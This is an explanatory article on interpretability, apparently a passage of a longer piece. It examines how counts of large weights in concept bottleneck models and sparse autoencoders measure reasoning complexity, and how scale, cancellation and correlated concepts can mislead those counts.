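# Defining the complexity of a learned concept: what a count of large weights measures

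## What a concept, a weight and complexity mean here

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers often want to describe how complex a network's reasoning is. Many do this by listing the properties that feed into a decision, or the internal variables behind one such property, and counting how many have a large weight. They treat a low count as a sign of simple reasoning.

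Consider a classifier that names the bird in a photograph. The network's layers turn the image into a long list of numbers, one for each *neuron*, a unit that adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. A neuron's output for an image is its *activation*. The classifier uses the activations to compute values for properties such as "red crown" and "chisel-shaped bill", then uses those values to compute a score for "woodpecker".

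"Red crown" is a *concept*, a property that a person can name and that the model represents. A *feature* is a variable inside the model from which the model computes concepts or outputs. Neurons are the obvious candidates for features, though there are others. Usage of "concept" varies. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count any reusable unit of information as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, say the literature has no precise definition and propose treating a concept as the set of examples to which it applies. The narrower sense, which requires a name, suits explanations for people, who need names for the concepts an explanation lists.

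A *weight* is the number the model multiplies an activation by before adding the result to an output. Suppose that on one photograph "red crown" has the value 1.0, "chisel-shaped bill" 0.8 and "webbed feet" 0, and that their weights toward "woodpecker" are 2, 3 and −4. The score is 2.0 + 2.4 + 0 = 4.4. Each product in that sum is a *contribution*. "Webbed feet" has the largest absolute weight but contributes nothing, because this bird has no webbed feet. After training, the weights are the same for every photograph, but the contributions vary. A concept that is present can also contribute almost nothing. In one bird prediction from *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), a solid breast pattern has a predicted value of 0.99 and a contribution that rounds to zero.

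A calculation that only multiplies and adds, like the one above, is a *linear readout*. Counting relies heavily on linear readouts because they give each concept exactly one weight per output. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built concept-based classifiers for two tasks. They used a single linear layer to compute bird species from the concepts, but a three-layer network to compute the arthritis grade in knee x-rays. In the knee model, no single number connects "bone spur" to the grade, so there is no obvious weight to count.

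### Two places to count

The bird classifier works in two steps, and a researcher can count at either. One count gives the number of features that make up "red crown". The other gives the number of concepts that make up "woodpecker". Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write models of this kind in a form that makes the two places easy to see:

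$$c = \sigma(W_c\,a + b_c), \qquad y = \mathrm{softmax}(W_y\,c + b_y)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $c$ the list of concept values and $y$ the list of class probabilities. The function $\sigma$ maps each concept value to a number between 0 and 1, softmax turns class scores into probabilities, and the $b$ terms are constants. The weights are in two tables: $W_c$ has one row per concept and one column per feature, and $W_y$ has one row per class and one column per concept. Counting the large entries in the "red crown" row of $W_c$ gives features per concept, and counting those in the "woodpecker" row of $W_y$ gives concepts per class.

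The number of concepts behind a decision and the number of neurons behind each concept don't constrain each other. A model could identify a woodpecker from two concepts that it reads from five hundred neurons each, or from forty concepts that it reads from one neuron each. Discussions of simple models switch between the two numbers, which is easy to do because researchers use "sparsity" for both. *VLG-CBM* (2024), a method for training concept-based image classifiers, controls sparsity in the final layer and reports accuracy when a class has five concepts on average. Rocchi and colleagues use sparsity to mean how few internal features can rebuild one named concept. The word can also refer to the average number of features active on one input. Zhang and colleagues rightly separate that average from the number of neurons assigned to a concept, because thirty features may be active on a photograph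 of a woodpecker even if "red crown" depends on one of them.

The list of concepts depends partly on choices people made before training. Most of this work uses a dataset called CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), each image originally had one annotator, who marked 312 attributes and how certain they were. Koh and colleagues reduced the attributes to 112 and set their values by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. The label "black wing" then describes the species, and only indirectly the photograph.

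The 112 attributes also overlap, which inflates counts. "Red wing" and "black wing" are separate yes-or-no concepts, although both describe wing colour. When Koh and colleagues simulated a person correcting the model's mistakes, they grouped such attributes, assuming that someone who looks at a wing reports its colour once. A model that uses four wing colours to tell two species apart therefore scores four if attributes are counted separately and one if they are grouped, even though its weights are the same.

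### Probes and bottlenecks

To count the features behind "red crown", researchers must first find where the network computes it. One tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the activations of a finished network to predict some property. Researchers show the network many birds with and without red crowns, record the activations, and fit weights that separate the two groups. If the probe is linear, its weights provide the row needed for the count. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues note that probing does not in general provide causal evidence.

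The other tool builds the concepts in from the start. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts and then computes its output from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues showed that an ordinary image network needs little change to become one. They resized one layer to have one neuron per concept and added a training penalty for wrong concept values. A person can then change a concept, say from "red crown" to "no red crown", and see whether the predicted species changes.

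In their bird experiments, the most accurate bottleneck model misidentified the species in 19.9 per cent of test images, compared with 17.5 per cent for the same network trained without concepts. But the bottleneck models predicted the concepts more accurately, with an average concept error of about 0.03, compared with 0.09 for linear probes on the ordinary network. A row of probe weights therefore describes a less accurate version of "red crown" than the one in the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues also raise the more basic concern that, even with an accurate probe, it remains unclear how to change the activations to alter that one concept without affecting the others.

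In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) review more than a hundred works on bottleneck models. They describe a typical design in which a high-capacity deep network turns the image into concept values, and a deliberately simple predictor, often linear, turns those values into the answer. The count of concepts per class describes only the predictor.

### More features than neurons

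So far the features have been neurons. This is often a poor choice because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated. A neuron that fires for red crowns might also fire for brake lights.

One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. This is possible because a feature can be a *direction*, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, and a layer has room for far more directions than neurons if the directions need not be at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles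 and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored extra features along overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. However, rare features are seldom active at the same time, and the network's nonlinear step can filter out faint signals.

Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they may seem, because they can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

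If features are directions, a *sparse autoencoder* is one way to look for them. It is a second network, trained to approximate the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. We write this as $h \approx Dz$, where $h$ is the list of activations, the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, and $z$ gives the amount of each direction to use. Standard training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. Ideally, each entry still in use responds to one recognisable thing, and a researcher can then count how many entries "red crown" needs.

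The answer depends on the dictionary. According to Rocchi and colleagues, small changes in the sparsity setting, the dictionary size or the training run can produce very different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations about equally well. One might represent red crowns with a single entry and another with six, and reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either.

This is an instance of a general problem with choosing a *basis*, the set of directions that a researcher treats as the features. Elhage and colleagues illustrate it with word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models encode words. Applying a random invertible linear transformation to all the embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that follow, changes the coordinates completely but leaves the model's output the same for every input. A count of large weights on those coordinates will generally change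 too. Neurons are a less arbitrary basis when a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, because this distinguishes them from other directions. Even then, the model's features need not line up with the neurons.

### The two claims in "distributed"

The idea of a concept spread over many units is much older than sparse autoencoders. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local representations, in which one unit stands for each item, with distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many items.

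That definition combines two properties, spread and sharing, which can occur separately. If ten neurons respond to red crowns and to nothing else, the concept is spread across several neurons but shares them with no other concept. Sharing occurs without spread when a single neuron is the only source of both "red crown" and "brake light". A concept is *distributed* if the model reads it from many features, and features are *entangled* if each serves several concepts, so that changing one concept disturbs others.

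Hinton and colleagues joined the two for efficiency. Their example is a set of units that together encode the position of a point, where each unit switches on whenever the point falls inside its own circular zone. When the zones are large and overlap, each point activates many units and each unit responds to many points. Larger zones make each unit less informative about the position, but they make the combined encoding more accurate. Accuracy grows in proportion to $n r^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the number of zones, $r$ their radius and $k$ the number of dimensions, so in six dimensions doubling the radius makes the encoding 32 times as accurate. The scheme fails when many points are crowded together, a condition similar to the one Elhage and colleagues found for superposition.

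Zhang and colleagues reach a related result by counting combinations. If each concept needs its own distinct set of neurons, ten neurons can represent at most 10 concepts with one neuron per set, 55 with up to two, and 175 with up to three. A real network may represent far fewer, but spreading concepts over overlapping sets of neurons increases capacity.

In the 1986 account, sharing also helps a network generalize. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it adjusts connections that also serve its pattern for gorillas, so the new fact carries over to similar animals. Hinton and colleagues call this effect interference when the items are unrelated. Entanglement is therefore hard to treat as simply a defect, or as a sign of muddled reasoning.

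For the count of large weights, one claim concerns a row of $W_c$ and the other a column. The "red crown" row shows spread, meaning how many features that concept relies on. Sharing is visible only in a column, as the number of concepts that rely on one feature. Two concepts can each have a count of one and still be impossible to change separately, if their large weights are on the same feature.

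### Three things called complexity

People who call a model's reasoning complex may mean that its concepts are complicated to compute. "Red crown" might need little more than a patch of colour in the right place, while "aggressive posture" would take a longer computation over more of the image. Counting features per concept is an attempt to measure this, but counting concepts per class leaves it out. A bottleneck model with a five-concept explanation still uses a deep network to compute those concepts, and the explanation covers only the steps after that.

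They may instead mean that a decision draws on many concepts. Even then, the figure depends on whether the count covers the whole model or a single decision. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a classifier for the CUB birds that has 271 concepts with nonzero weights, though about five of them are enough to explain the prediction on an average photograph. The larger figure is a *weight count*, the number of concepts in the whole model whose weight is nonzero or exceeds a threshold. The smaller is a *contribution count*, the number of concepts needed to cover a set share of all absolute contributions to a decision, in this case 95 per cent.

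The remaining sense of complexity is how much effort a person needs to follow the reasoning, which is often the reason for counting concepts. *VLG-CBM* uses five concepts per class so that users can inspect them all without much effort, and Knab and colleagues also want a concept set small enough for people to examine. These aims are sensible, but the number of concepts could be a poor measure of effort. Five obscure anatomical terms may be harder for a reader to understand than ten colours, and a short list doesn't help if its names misdescribe what the model computes.

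A bird classifier can score low on any one of these and high on the others. The question is which of them, if any, a single count of large weights tracks.

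## How the count of large weights is made

In an ordinary image classifier, almost every weight in the final layer is nonzero, so counting the nonzero ones only gives the size of the layer. Researchers therefore usually fit a new final layer with few nonzero weights and count those. Much of the work on bottleneck models does this with a procedure from *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021).

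### Fitting a sparse layer

The procedure first *standardises* each concept by subtracting its average over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. This matters because the next step penalises large weights, whatever units the concepts are in. Without standardising, a concept whose values run from 0 to 0.01 would need a weight a hundred times larger than one whose values run from 0 to 1 to have the same effect, so the penalty would remove it early.

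Standardising also lets an absent concept affect a score. Suppose 10 per cent of the photographs show webbed feet. The average is then 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.3, so a bird with webbed feet gets the value 3 and a bird without them gets −0.33. With a weight of −4 toward "woodpecker", the missing feet add 1.33 to the woodpecker score, whereas the raw value of 0 would add nothing. Explanations list this contribution as "NOT webbed feet". *VLG-CBM* reports that absent concepts make up 0.56 per cent of the five largest contributions to a prediction on CUB for its own method, and 23.10 per cent for LF-CBM, an earlier method that gets its list of concepts from a language model.

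The next step fits the weights by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}\big(W_y c_i+b_y,\;y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W_y\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert W_y\rVert_1\Big]$$

Here $c_i$ holds the standardised concept values for image $i$, and $y_i$ is its correct class. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the layer gives the correct class a low probability. The bracket is the *elastic-net* penalty, a mixture of the sum of squared weights, $\lVert W_y\rVert_2^2$, and the sum of absolute weights, $\lVert W_y\rVert_1$. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ sets the mixture. A common choice is $\alpha = 0.99$, which puts nearly all the emphasis on the sum of absolute weights.

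That emphasis is what produces zeros. The pull of a squared penalty fades as a weight shrinks, so small weights stay small without vanishing. An absolute penalty pulls just as hard on a small weight as on a large one, and takes weak weights all the way to zero. A simpler problem shows this exactly. If the layer predicts a single number by least squares from standardised concepts that are uncorrelated with each other, the best weight for concept $j$ is

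$$w_j=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\rho_j)\,\max(|\rho_j|-\lambda\alpha,\;0)}{1+\lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the covariance between the concept and the number to be predicted. Take three concepts with covariances of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.12. At $\lambda = 0.1$ their weights are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.02. At $\lambda = 0.2$ they are 0.40, 0.20 and 0, so the count drops from three to two and the survivors shrink as well. Real concepts are correlated, which means that a weight also depends on what else is on the list. "Red crown" may drop to zero because "red forehead" already does its work.

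The solver starts with a penalty strength $\lambda$ so high that every weight is zero, then lowers it in steps and saves the weights at each one. This series of layers, from empty to dense, is called a *regularisation path*. Wong and colleagues picked the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they found that 20 to 30 features per class, out of the network's 2,048, were enough for an accurate layer. The layer they chose for further study scored 72.24 per cent, against 74.03 per cent for the dense layer.

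*VLG-CBM* aims for a set count instead. It fits layers at fifty penalty strengths, picks the one whose count is closest to the target, and deletes the smallest remaining weights until the count is exact. With 200 bird species and a target of five weights per species, the finished layer has 1,000 nonzero weights. If the closest layer had 1,030, the method would delete the thirty smallest.

Even a count of nonzero weights depends on a threshold. *Take 5* (2023) explains that the solver sets any weight below a small cutoff to zero after each step. The nonzero weights are those large enough to remain after this clipping and the final deletion.

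A count of five is usually the researcher's choice, and the interesting result is how much accuracy the model keeps at that count. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) treats the count as an outcome and reports values between about 25 and 34 for several methods on five datasets. Those values reflect the strength of the chosen penalty as well as how the models work. I would be wary of comparing a count of 5 in one paper with a count of 30 in another without also comparing the accuracies.

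### Counting weights per class

*VLG-CBM* calls its count the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC). For a layer with $C$ classes and $K$ concepts it is

$$\mathrm{NEC}(W_y)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{(W_y)_{rk}\neq 0\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so NEC is the number of nonzero weights in the layer divided by the number of classes.

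The paper gives three reasons for using the NEC. The first is information leakage, where concept values carry information about the answer beyond what the concepts' names mean. Even randomly generated concepts support an accurate classifier when the NEC is large, but they do much worse when it is small. The second is that people can recognise an object from a few visual features, while a model may use tens or hundreds, so a small NEC brings its explanations closer to what a person can use. The third is fair comparison, because some earlier methods limited the total number of concepts and others limited the number per class, and their accuracies came from models of very different sparsity. The paper proposes comparing accuracy at an NEC of 5, and the average accuracy at 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

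NEC is a weaker basis for fair comparison than it looks, because very different designs can have the same score. A dense layer with only five concepts has an NEC of 5, and so does a sparse layer that spreads several hundred concepts across 200 species. LM4CV, which has a dense layer, must use the same five concepts to distinguish all 200 species. At an NEC of 5, it classifies 3.63 per cent of the CUB test images correctly, compared with 60.38 per cent for VLG-CBM on the same underlying network. *VLG-CBM* attributes the failure to the dense layer, which is reasonable if the aim is a short explanation for each class. Someone who wanted a short list of concepts for the whole model would count differently. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports the size of the whole concept set, together with the smallest number of concepts, taken in a fixed order, that reaches 90, 95 or 98 per cent of the model's full accuracy.

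NEC is also an average. In VLG-CBM models with an NEC of 5, most classes have about five nonzero weights, but a few have more.

### Counting contributions per decision

Fixing NEC also fixes the total number of nonzero weights, which limits how many concepts a model with few classes can use. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the layer has 15 nonzero weights and can use at most 15 concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* argues that a class may need more concepts than this allows. For example, ImageNet's pineapple photographs include peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field, and a model could need different concepts for each, even if a few are enough for any one photograph.

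The paper's alternative, the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), is a contribution count averaged over every image and class. Write $u^{(i)}_{k,r}=|c^{(i)}_k\,(W_y)_{rk}|$ for the absolute contribution of concept $k$ to class $r$ on image $i$, and $u^{(i)}_{(s),r}$ for the $s$-th largest of these. Then

$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau=\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\min\Big\{m:\;\sum_{s=1}^{m}u^{(i)}_{(s),r}\;\ge\;\tau\sum_{k=1}^{K}u^{(i)}_{k,r}\Big\}$$

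The minimum is the number of concepts needed to cover a share $\tau$ of the total contribution, counting from the largest contribution down. The paper sets $\tau$ to 0.95 and, as before, adjusts the penalty to reach a target NCC.

At $\tau = 1$ the two counts agree if no concept value is exactly zero, because every nonzero weight then contributes and full coverage needs all of them. Standardised values are almost never exactly zero. Lowering $\tau$ can only reduce the number of weights needed, so an NCC of 5 is a looser limit than an NEC of 5. The paper's own method, M-CBM, takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder. Its accuracy under both limits is given below, where ISIC2018 is a set of skin-lesion photographs.

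| Dataset | Classes | Original network | M-CBM, NCC = 5 | M-CBM, NEC = 5 | Concepts in use (NCC / NEC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 76.67% | 73.70% | 72.54% | 271 / 253 |
| ISIC2018 | 7 | 79.37% | 72.75% | 69.38% | 47 / 29 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.15% | 72.18% | 71.23% | 2,572 / 2,343 |

At an NCC of 5, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by about three points on CUB and four on ImageNet, which are small losses for such short explanations.

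The table only modestly supports the argument about vocabulary. ISIC2018 is the one dataset where the cap could matter, since seven classes at an NEC of 5 allow at most 35 concepts and M-CBM has 73 available. Switching to NCC helps most there, by 3.4 points, compared with 1.2 on CUB and 1.0 on ImageNet. But the lesion classes are very uneven in size. On balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, the gain is only 1.2 points, about the same as the gain in plain accuracy on CUB, where the cap of 1,000 is far above the 278 concepts available. Much of the improvement may come from the looser limit.

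NCC also averages over every class, so for one ImageNet photograph, 999 of the 1,000 tallies concern classes the model did not predict. The paper allows for a version restricted to the predicted class, and Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) had already used such a count in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*. Their averages on ImageNet ranged from 3.8 to 8.8 concepts, depending on the model. Individual classes varied more. "Goldfish" and "umbrella" typically needed a single concept, while "golden retriever" was among those needing about thirteen.

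### Counts without a threshold

Hurley and Rickard (2008), who compare fifteen measures in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, object to counting nonzero values because a tiny value then counts as much as a very large one. Counting only values above a threshold helps, but the result then depends on the threshold. NCC has a similar weakness because its 95 per cent figure is also a choice.

Two other counts avoid this by working with shares. Divide each absolute contribution by the total to get a share $p_j$, and compute either the exponential of the entropy or the *participation ratio*:

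$$N_H=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big),\qquad N_P=\frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

Both formulas give $n$ when $n$ concepts contribute equally and approach 1 when one concept dominates. The participation ratio squares the shares, so small contributions affect it less. It is the inverse square of a measure on Hurley and Rickard's list, which divides the square root of the sum of squares by the sum of absolute values.

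Suppose five concepts all have an activation of 1 and their weights toward "woodpecker" are 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The contributions equal the weights and add up to 1, so they are also the shares.

| Count | Result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 5 | all five |
| Weights of at least 0.1 | 3 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 95 per cent coverage | 4 | 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.95 |
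| Exponential of the entropy | 3.4 | exp(1.238) |
| Participation ratio | 2.8 | 1 / 0.355 |

The same decision therefore uses between 2.8 and 5 concepts, depending on the measure. Changes that hardly matter also affect some measures but not others. Doubling every weight and constant in the layer doesn't change the predicted class for any photograph, but it raises the count of weights of at least 0.1 from three to five. The other four results stay the same. Lowering the coverage from 95 to 90 per cent reduces the coverage-based count from four to three.

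A count without a threshold still requires choices. Hurley and Rickard's entropy measure uses shares of the squared values, and the exponential of the entropy of those shares is 2.1 in this example. A fractional count such as 2.8 also doesn't determine how many concepts to show a user, whereas a coverage count of four comes with a list of four concepts.

Hurley and Rickard favour the Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality. It is the only one of the fifteen measures that meets all six of their criteria, but two of those criteria seem wrong for explanations. One requires sparsity to stay the same when every value is duplicated, but checking ten concepts takes a reader more work than checking five, and all the counts in the table double. The other requires sparsity to rise when zeros are added to the list. Adding five unused concepts to the woodpecker example raises the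 Gini index from 0.46 to 0.73, although the model's decision stays the same.

### Keeping only the largest weights

If a layer wasn't trained to be sparse, its five largest weights per class may not account for its predictions, so reporting them is an easier but unreliable substitute for training a sparse layer. *VLG-CBM* tests this on CUB by keeping each class's five largest weights, setting the rest to zero and checking how many predictions change. In the VLG-CBM model trained to an NEC of 5, 0.12 per cent of predictions changed. In three models trained without that limit, the figures were 49.21 per cent for LF-CBM, 81.40 per cent for LaBo (another method that gets its concepts from a language model) and 98.34 per cent for LM4CV.

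The low figure is almost guaranteed, because the cut removes very little from a model with an average of five nonzero weights per class. The other three figures are better evidence, and they show that five large weights can be a very poor summary of a layer that has many more. The paper presents the test as a check on explanations that list the five largest contributions, but the test selects by weight, and the largest contributions differ from one photograph to the next. The test doesn't show how well a list chosen separately for each photograph would do.

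Wong and colleagues had run a more informative version, which also measured accuracy with the top features removed. They used the ten largest weights for images and the five largest for text. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of their tasks. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time on the film reviews and 10 per cent on the scenes.

| Task | Layer | All features | Top features only | Top features removed |
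|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | dense | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 |
| ImageNet | sparse | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | dense | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | sparse | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |
| Ten kinds of scene | dense | 83.30 | 83.60 | 81.20 |
| Ten kinds of scene | sparse | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |

In the dense layer for film reviews, the five features with the largest weights do little better than chance on their own, and removing them lowers the score by 0.2 points. A list of large weights would be close to useless there. In the dense layer for scenes, the top ten features are enough by themselves, but so are all the others without them. The top features are both sufficient and necessary only in the sparse layers, partly because of how those layers were trained. A count of large weights is therefore much more reliable on a layer trained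 to be sparse.

### Sparse classes in a crowded model

A model can have few nonzero weights per class and still use most of its concepts on a typical photograph. Schrodi and colleagues counted a concept as active on an input if its value was nonzero and it had a nonzero weight toward at least one class. In VLG-CBM models trained with an NEC of 5, they found an average of 662 active concepts out of 671 per photograph on CUB and 3,019 out of 4,300 on ImageNet.

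Five weights for each of 200 species make 1,000 weights, which is enough for each of the 671 concepts to have a weight for at least one species. A concept can also affect the probability of a species for which its weight is zero. The class probabilities must add up to 1, so a concept that raises the score for "flicker" lowers the probability of "woodpecker".

Their remedy chooses concepts separately for each input. In the simplest version, the model keeps the $k$ concepts that match the image best, sets the others to zero, and passes the result to a sparse final layer trained with this step in place. On ImageNet this reduced the number of active concepts from 3,000 to 42 and accuracy from 79.80 to 79.32 per cent. On CUB, active concepts fell from 200 to 64 and accuracy from 75.15 to 74.96 per cent. Imposing a similar limit on a method designed without one can reduce accuracy far more. When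 *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) kept only the five highest activations of LF-CBM, LF-CBM's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fell from 39.7 to 25.0 per cent.

The count of active concepts probably overstates how many concepts these models rely on, since it includes every concept with any influence above zero. Selection cut the active concepts in the CUB model by two thirds, but Schrodi and colleagues found that the number needed for 95 per cent of the contributions to the predicted class fell only from 5.8 to 5.3.

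The appropriate count depends on what someone wants to explain. In a model with an NEC of 5, explaining why a photograph scored highly as a woodpecker involves about five concepts. Explaining why it was classified as a woodpecker rather than a flicker involves the weights of both classes, so about ten concepts at most. Explaining why it was classified as a woodpecker rather than any of the other 199 species can involve nearly every concept in the model.

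## Why weight size can misstate influence

The counts so far rely on the size of a weight, or of a contribution, to indicate how much a concept influences the output. This can go wrong even in a linear readout, where every weight is known exactly. There are more ways for it to go wrong inside a network, where researchers have to choose the features before they can measure any weights.

### Scale

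Suppose a bird classifier uses two raw measurements. "Bill curvature" has a weight of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and "wing length" has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A change of one standard deviation moves the score by 0.1 for curvature and by 1.0 for wing length. Counting only weights above 0.5 would therefore include curvature and leave out wing length, which has ten times the effect. Measuring wings in metres would raise its weight from 0.1 to 10 without changing any predictions.

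The usual fix is to multiply each weight by its concept's standard deviation, as fitting on standardised concepts does. This works less well for rare concepts. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a crest, "crest" has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and a raw weight of 5 becomes a standardised weight of 0.16. A threshold of 0.2 would drop the concept, even though a crest adds 5 to a bird's score. Standardised weights describe influence across the whole dataset, so they can't replace contributions for explaining a single photograph.

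The units of a sparse autoencoder's features are just as arbitrary. Doubling a feature's activation and halving the length of its dictionary direction gives the same reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that standard training removes this freedom by giving every direction a length of one. The activations of different features can still have very different ranges.

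Rescaling a whole function can also change how complex it looks. Doubling every weight in the woodpecker layer raised a thresholded count from three to five, and shrinking a function can make it look simpler. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) count connections between features inside language models. They train one sparse autoencoder on the inputs to a layer and another on its outputs. They then compute the *Jacobian*, a table of slopes that shows how much each output feature changes per small change in each input feature. For each token (a word or piece of a word), 32 features are active on each side, so at most 1,024 slopes are nonzero. They count the slopes above small thresholds such as 0.01. They find much sparser Jacobians in trained language models than in the same models with randomised weights, and conclude that models learn sparse computation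 during training.

jacob_drori, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objected that the count could fall for a trivial reason. If training only multiplied the layer's function by a small constant, every slope would shrink and fewer would pass the threshold, but the computation would be no simpler. For example, three of the slopes 0.5, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.005 exceed 0.01. After multiplication by 0.4, only one does.

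Farnik and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection, because their training penalises the sum of absolute slopes and could simply make them all smaller. Their test compares several norms, which measure overall size and have the form $L_p=(\sum_j |x_j|^p)^{1/p}$. A higher $p$ emphasises the largest values more. The table uses ten invented slopes to show why comparing norms helps.

| Slopes | $L_1$ | $L_4$ | Largest |
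|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1.0 and nine of 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All ten halved | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The nine small slopes set to zero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

$L_1$ falls by about half in both cases, but $L_4$ and the largest slope fall only when everything shrinks. By this test, the penalty made the slopes slightly smaller and much sparser. This answers the question well for the penalty, but the objection was about trained and randomised models, and answering it would require the same comparison between those.

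jacob_drori suggested a ratio such as $L_1/L_2$, which stays the same when every slope shrinks equally, but pointed out that even this fails if the activations stretch along one direction only. The slopes into the stretched feature then grow relative to the rest. Multiplying each slope by the standard deviation of its input feature and dividing by that of its output feature would undo such a stretch, provided that a retrained autoencoder still found the same features.

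### Cancellation

Contributions include the activation, so they don't depend on a concept's units, but they can still mislead when large ones have opposite signs. Suppose "barred wing" contributes +4.0 to the woodpecker score, "striped wing" −4.0 and "red crown" +0.5. The two wing concepts make up 94 per cent of the total absolute contribution of 8.5, so a contribution count at 90 per cent coverage is 2 and leaves out "red crown". But the wing contributions cancel, and the score is positive only because of "red crown".

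Other reasonable counts give different results from this one. The smallest set of concepts whose contributions come within 10 per cent of the score contains only "red crown", which gives a count of 1. Counting every concept whose removal would change the score by more than 10 per cent gives 3, because the score would become −3.5, 4.5 or 0, depending on which one is removed.

Whether to count the wing concepts depends on how they behave on other photographs. If they always take the same value as each other, their contributions cancel, so the pair never affects a prediction and can be ignored. If some birds have barred wings without stripes, the model relies on the difference between the two concepts, and leaving them out would hide much of its reasoning. A researcher can compare the two contributions over many photographs and merge concepts that consistently cancel before counting.

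Weights can also cancel across classes. A dense layer might give "feathers" a weight of 3 toward all 200 species. This adds 3 to every species' score for a feathered bird, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so no probability changes. The weight count still rises by 200. Subtracting a concept's median weight across classes removes the shared part. Layers trained with a penalty on absolute weights have little of this problem, because a shared weight increases the penalty without changing the predictions.

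### Correlated copies

Suppose "red crown" and "red forehead" have exactly the same value on every photograph, and their weights must add up to 0.8. *Ridge regression*, which penalises squared weights, gives each a weight of 0.4, since $0.4^2+0.4^2=0.32$ is less than $0.8^2=0.64$. In general, it gives each of $k$ identical predictors $1/k$ of the weight that one would get alone, as *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* explains. The *lasso*, which penalises absolute weights, has the same penalty of 0.8 for any split between the two, so it does not favour sharing the weight. When the copies differ slightly, it tends to select one and drop the others, as *Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods* describes.

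Ridge then has two nonzero weights and the lasso has one, although their predictions are the same. Counting only weights above a threshold of 0.5 reverses the order, since ridge has none and the lasso still has one.

The elastic net mixes the two penalties, and according to *Predicting survival times for neuroblastoma patients using RNA-seq expression profiles* it tends to keep or drop strongly correlated variables together. How far this holds depends on the mixture. Suppose a least-squares problem has two standardised concepts whose correlation is 0.99 and whose covariances with the target are 0.60 and 0.59. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and an even mixture ($\alpha = 0.5$), the best weights are 0.35 and 0.18. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the usual setting for bottleneck models, they are 0.50 and 0. The two solutions' predictions have a correlation of 0.999, even though the first solution uses both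 concepts and the second uses only one.

A sparse layer therefore gives a low count partly because the penalty discards near-duplicate concepts. This shortens the explanation, but the choice of which concept to keep can be close to arbitrary, and a reader may wrongly conclude that a discarded one, such as the forehead, is irrelevant. Counting groups of concepts that are almost always present together gives a steadier figure, but requires a cutoff for "almost always".

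### Split and absorbed features

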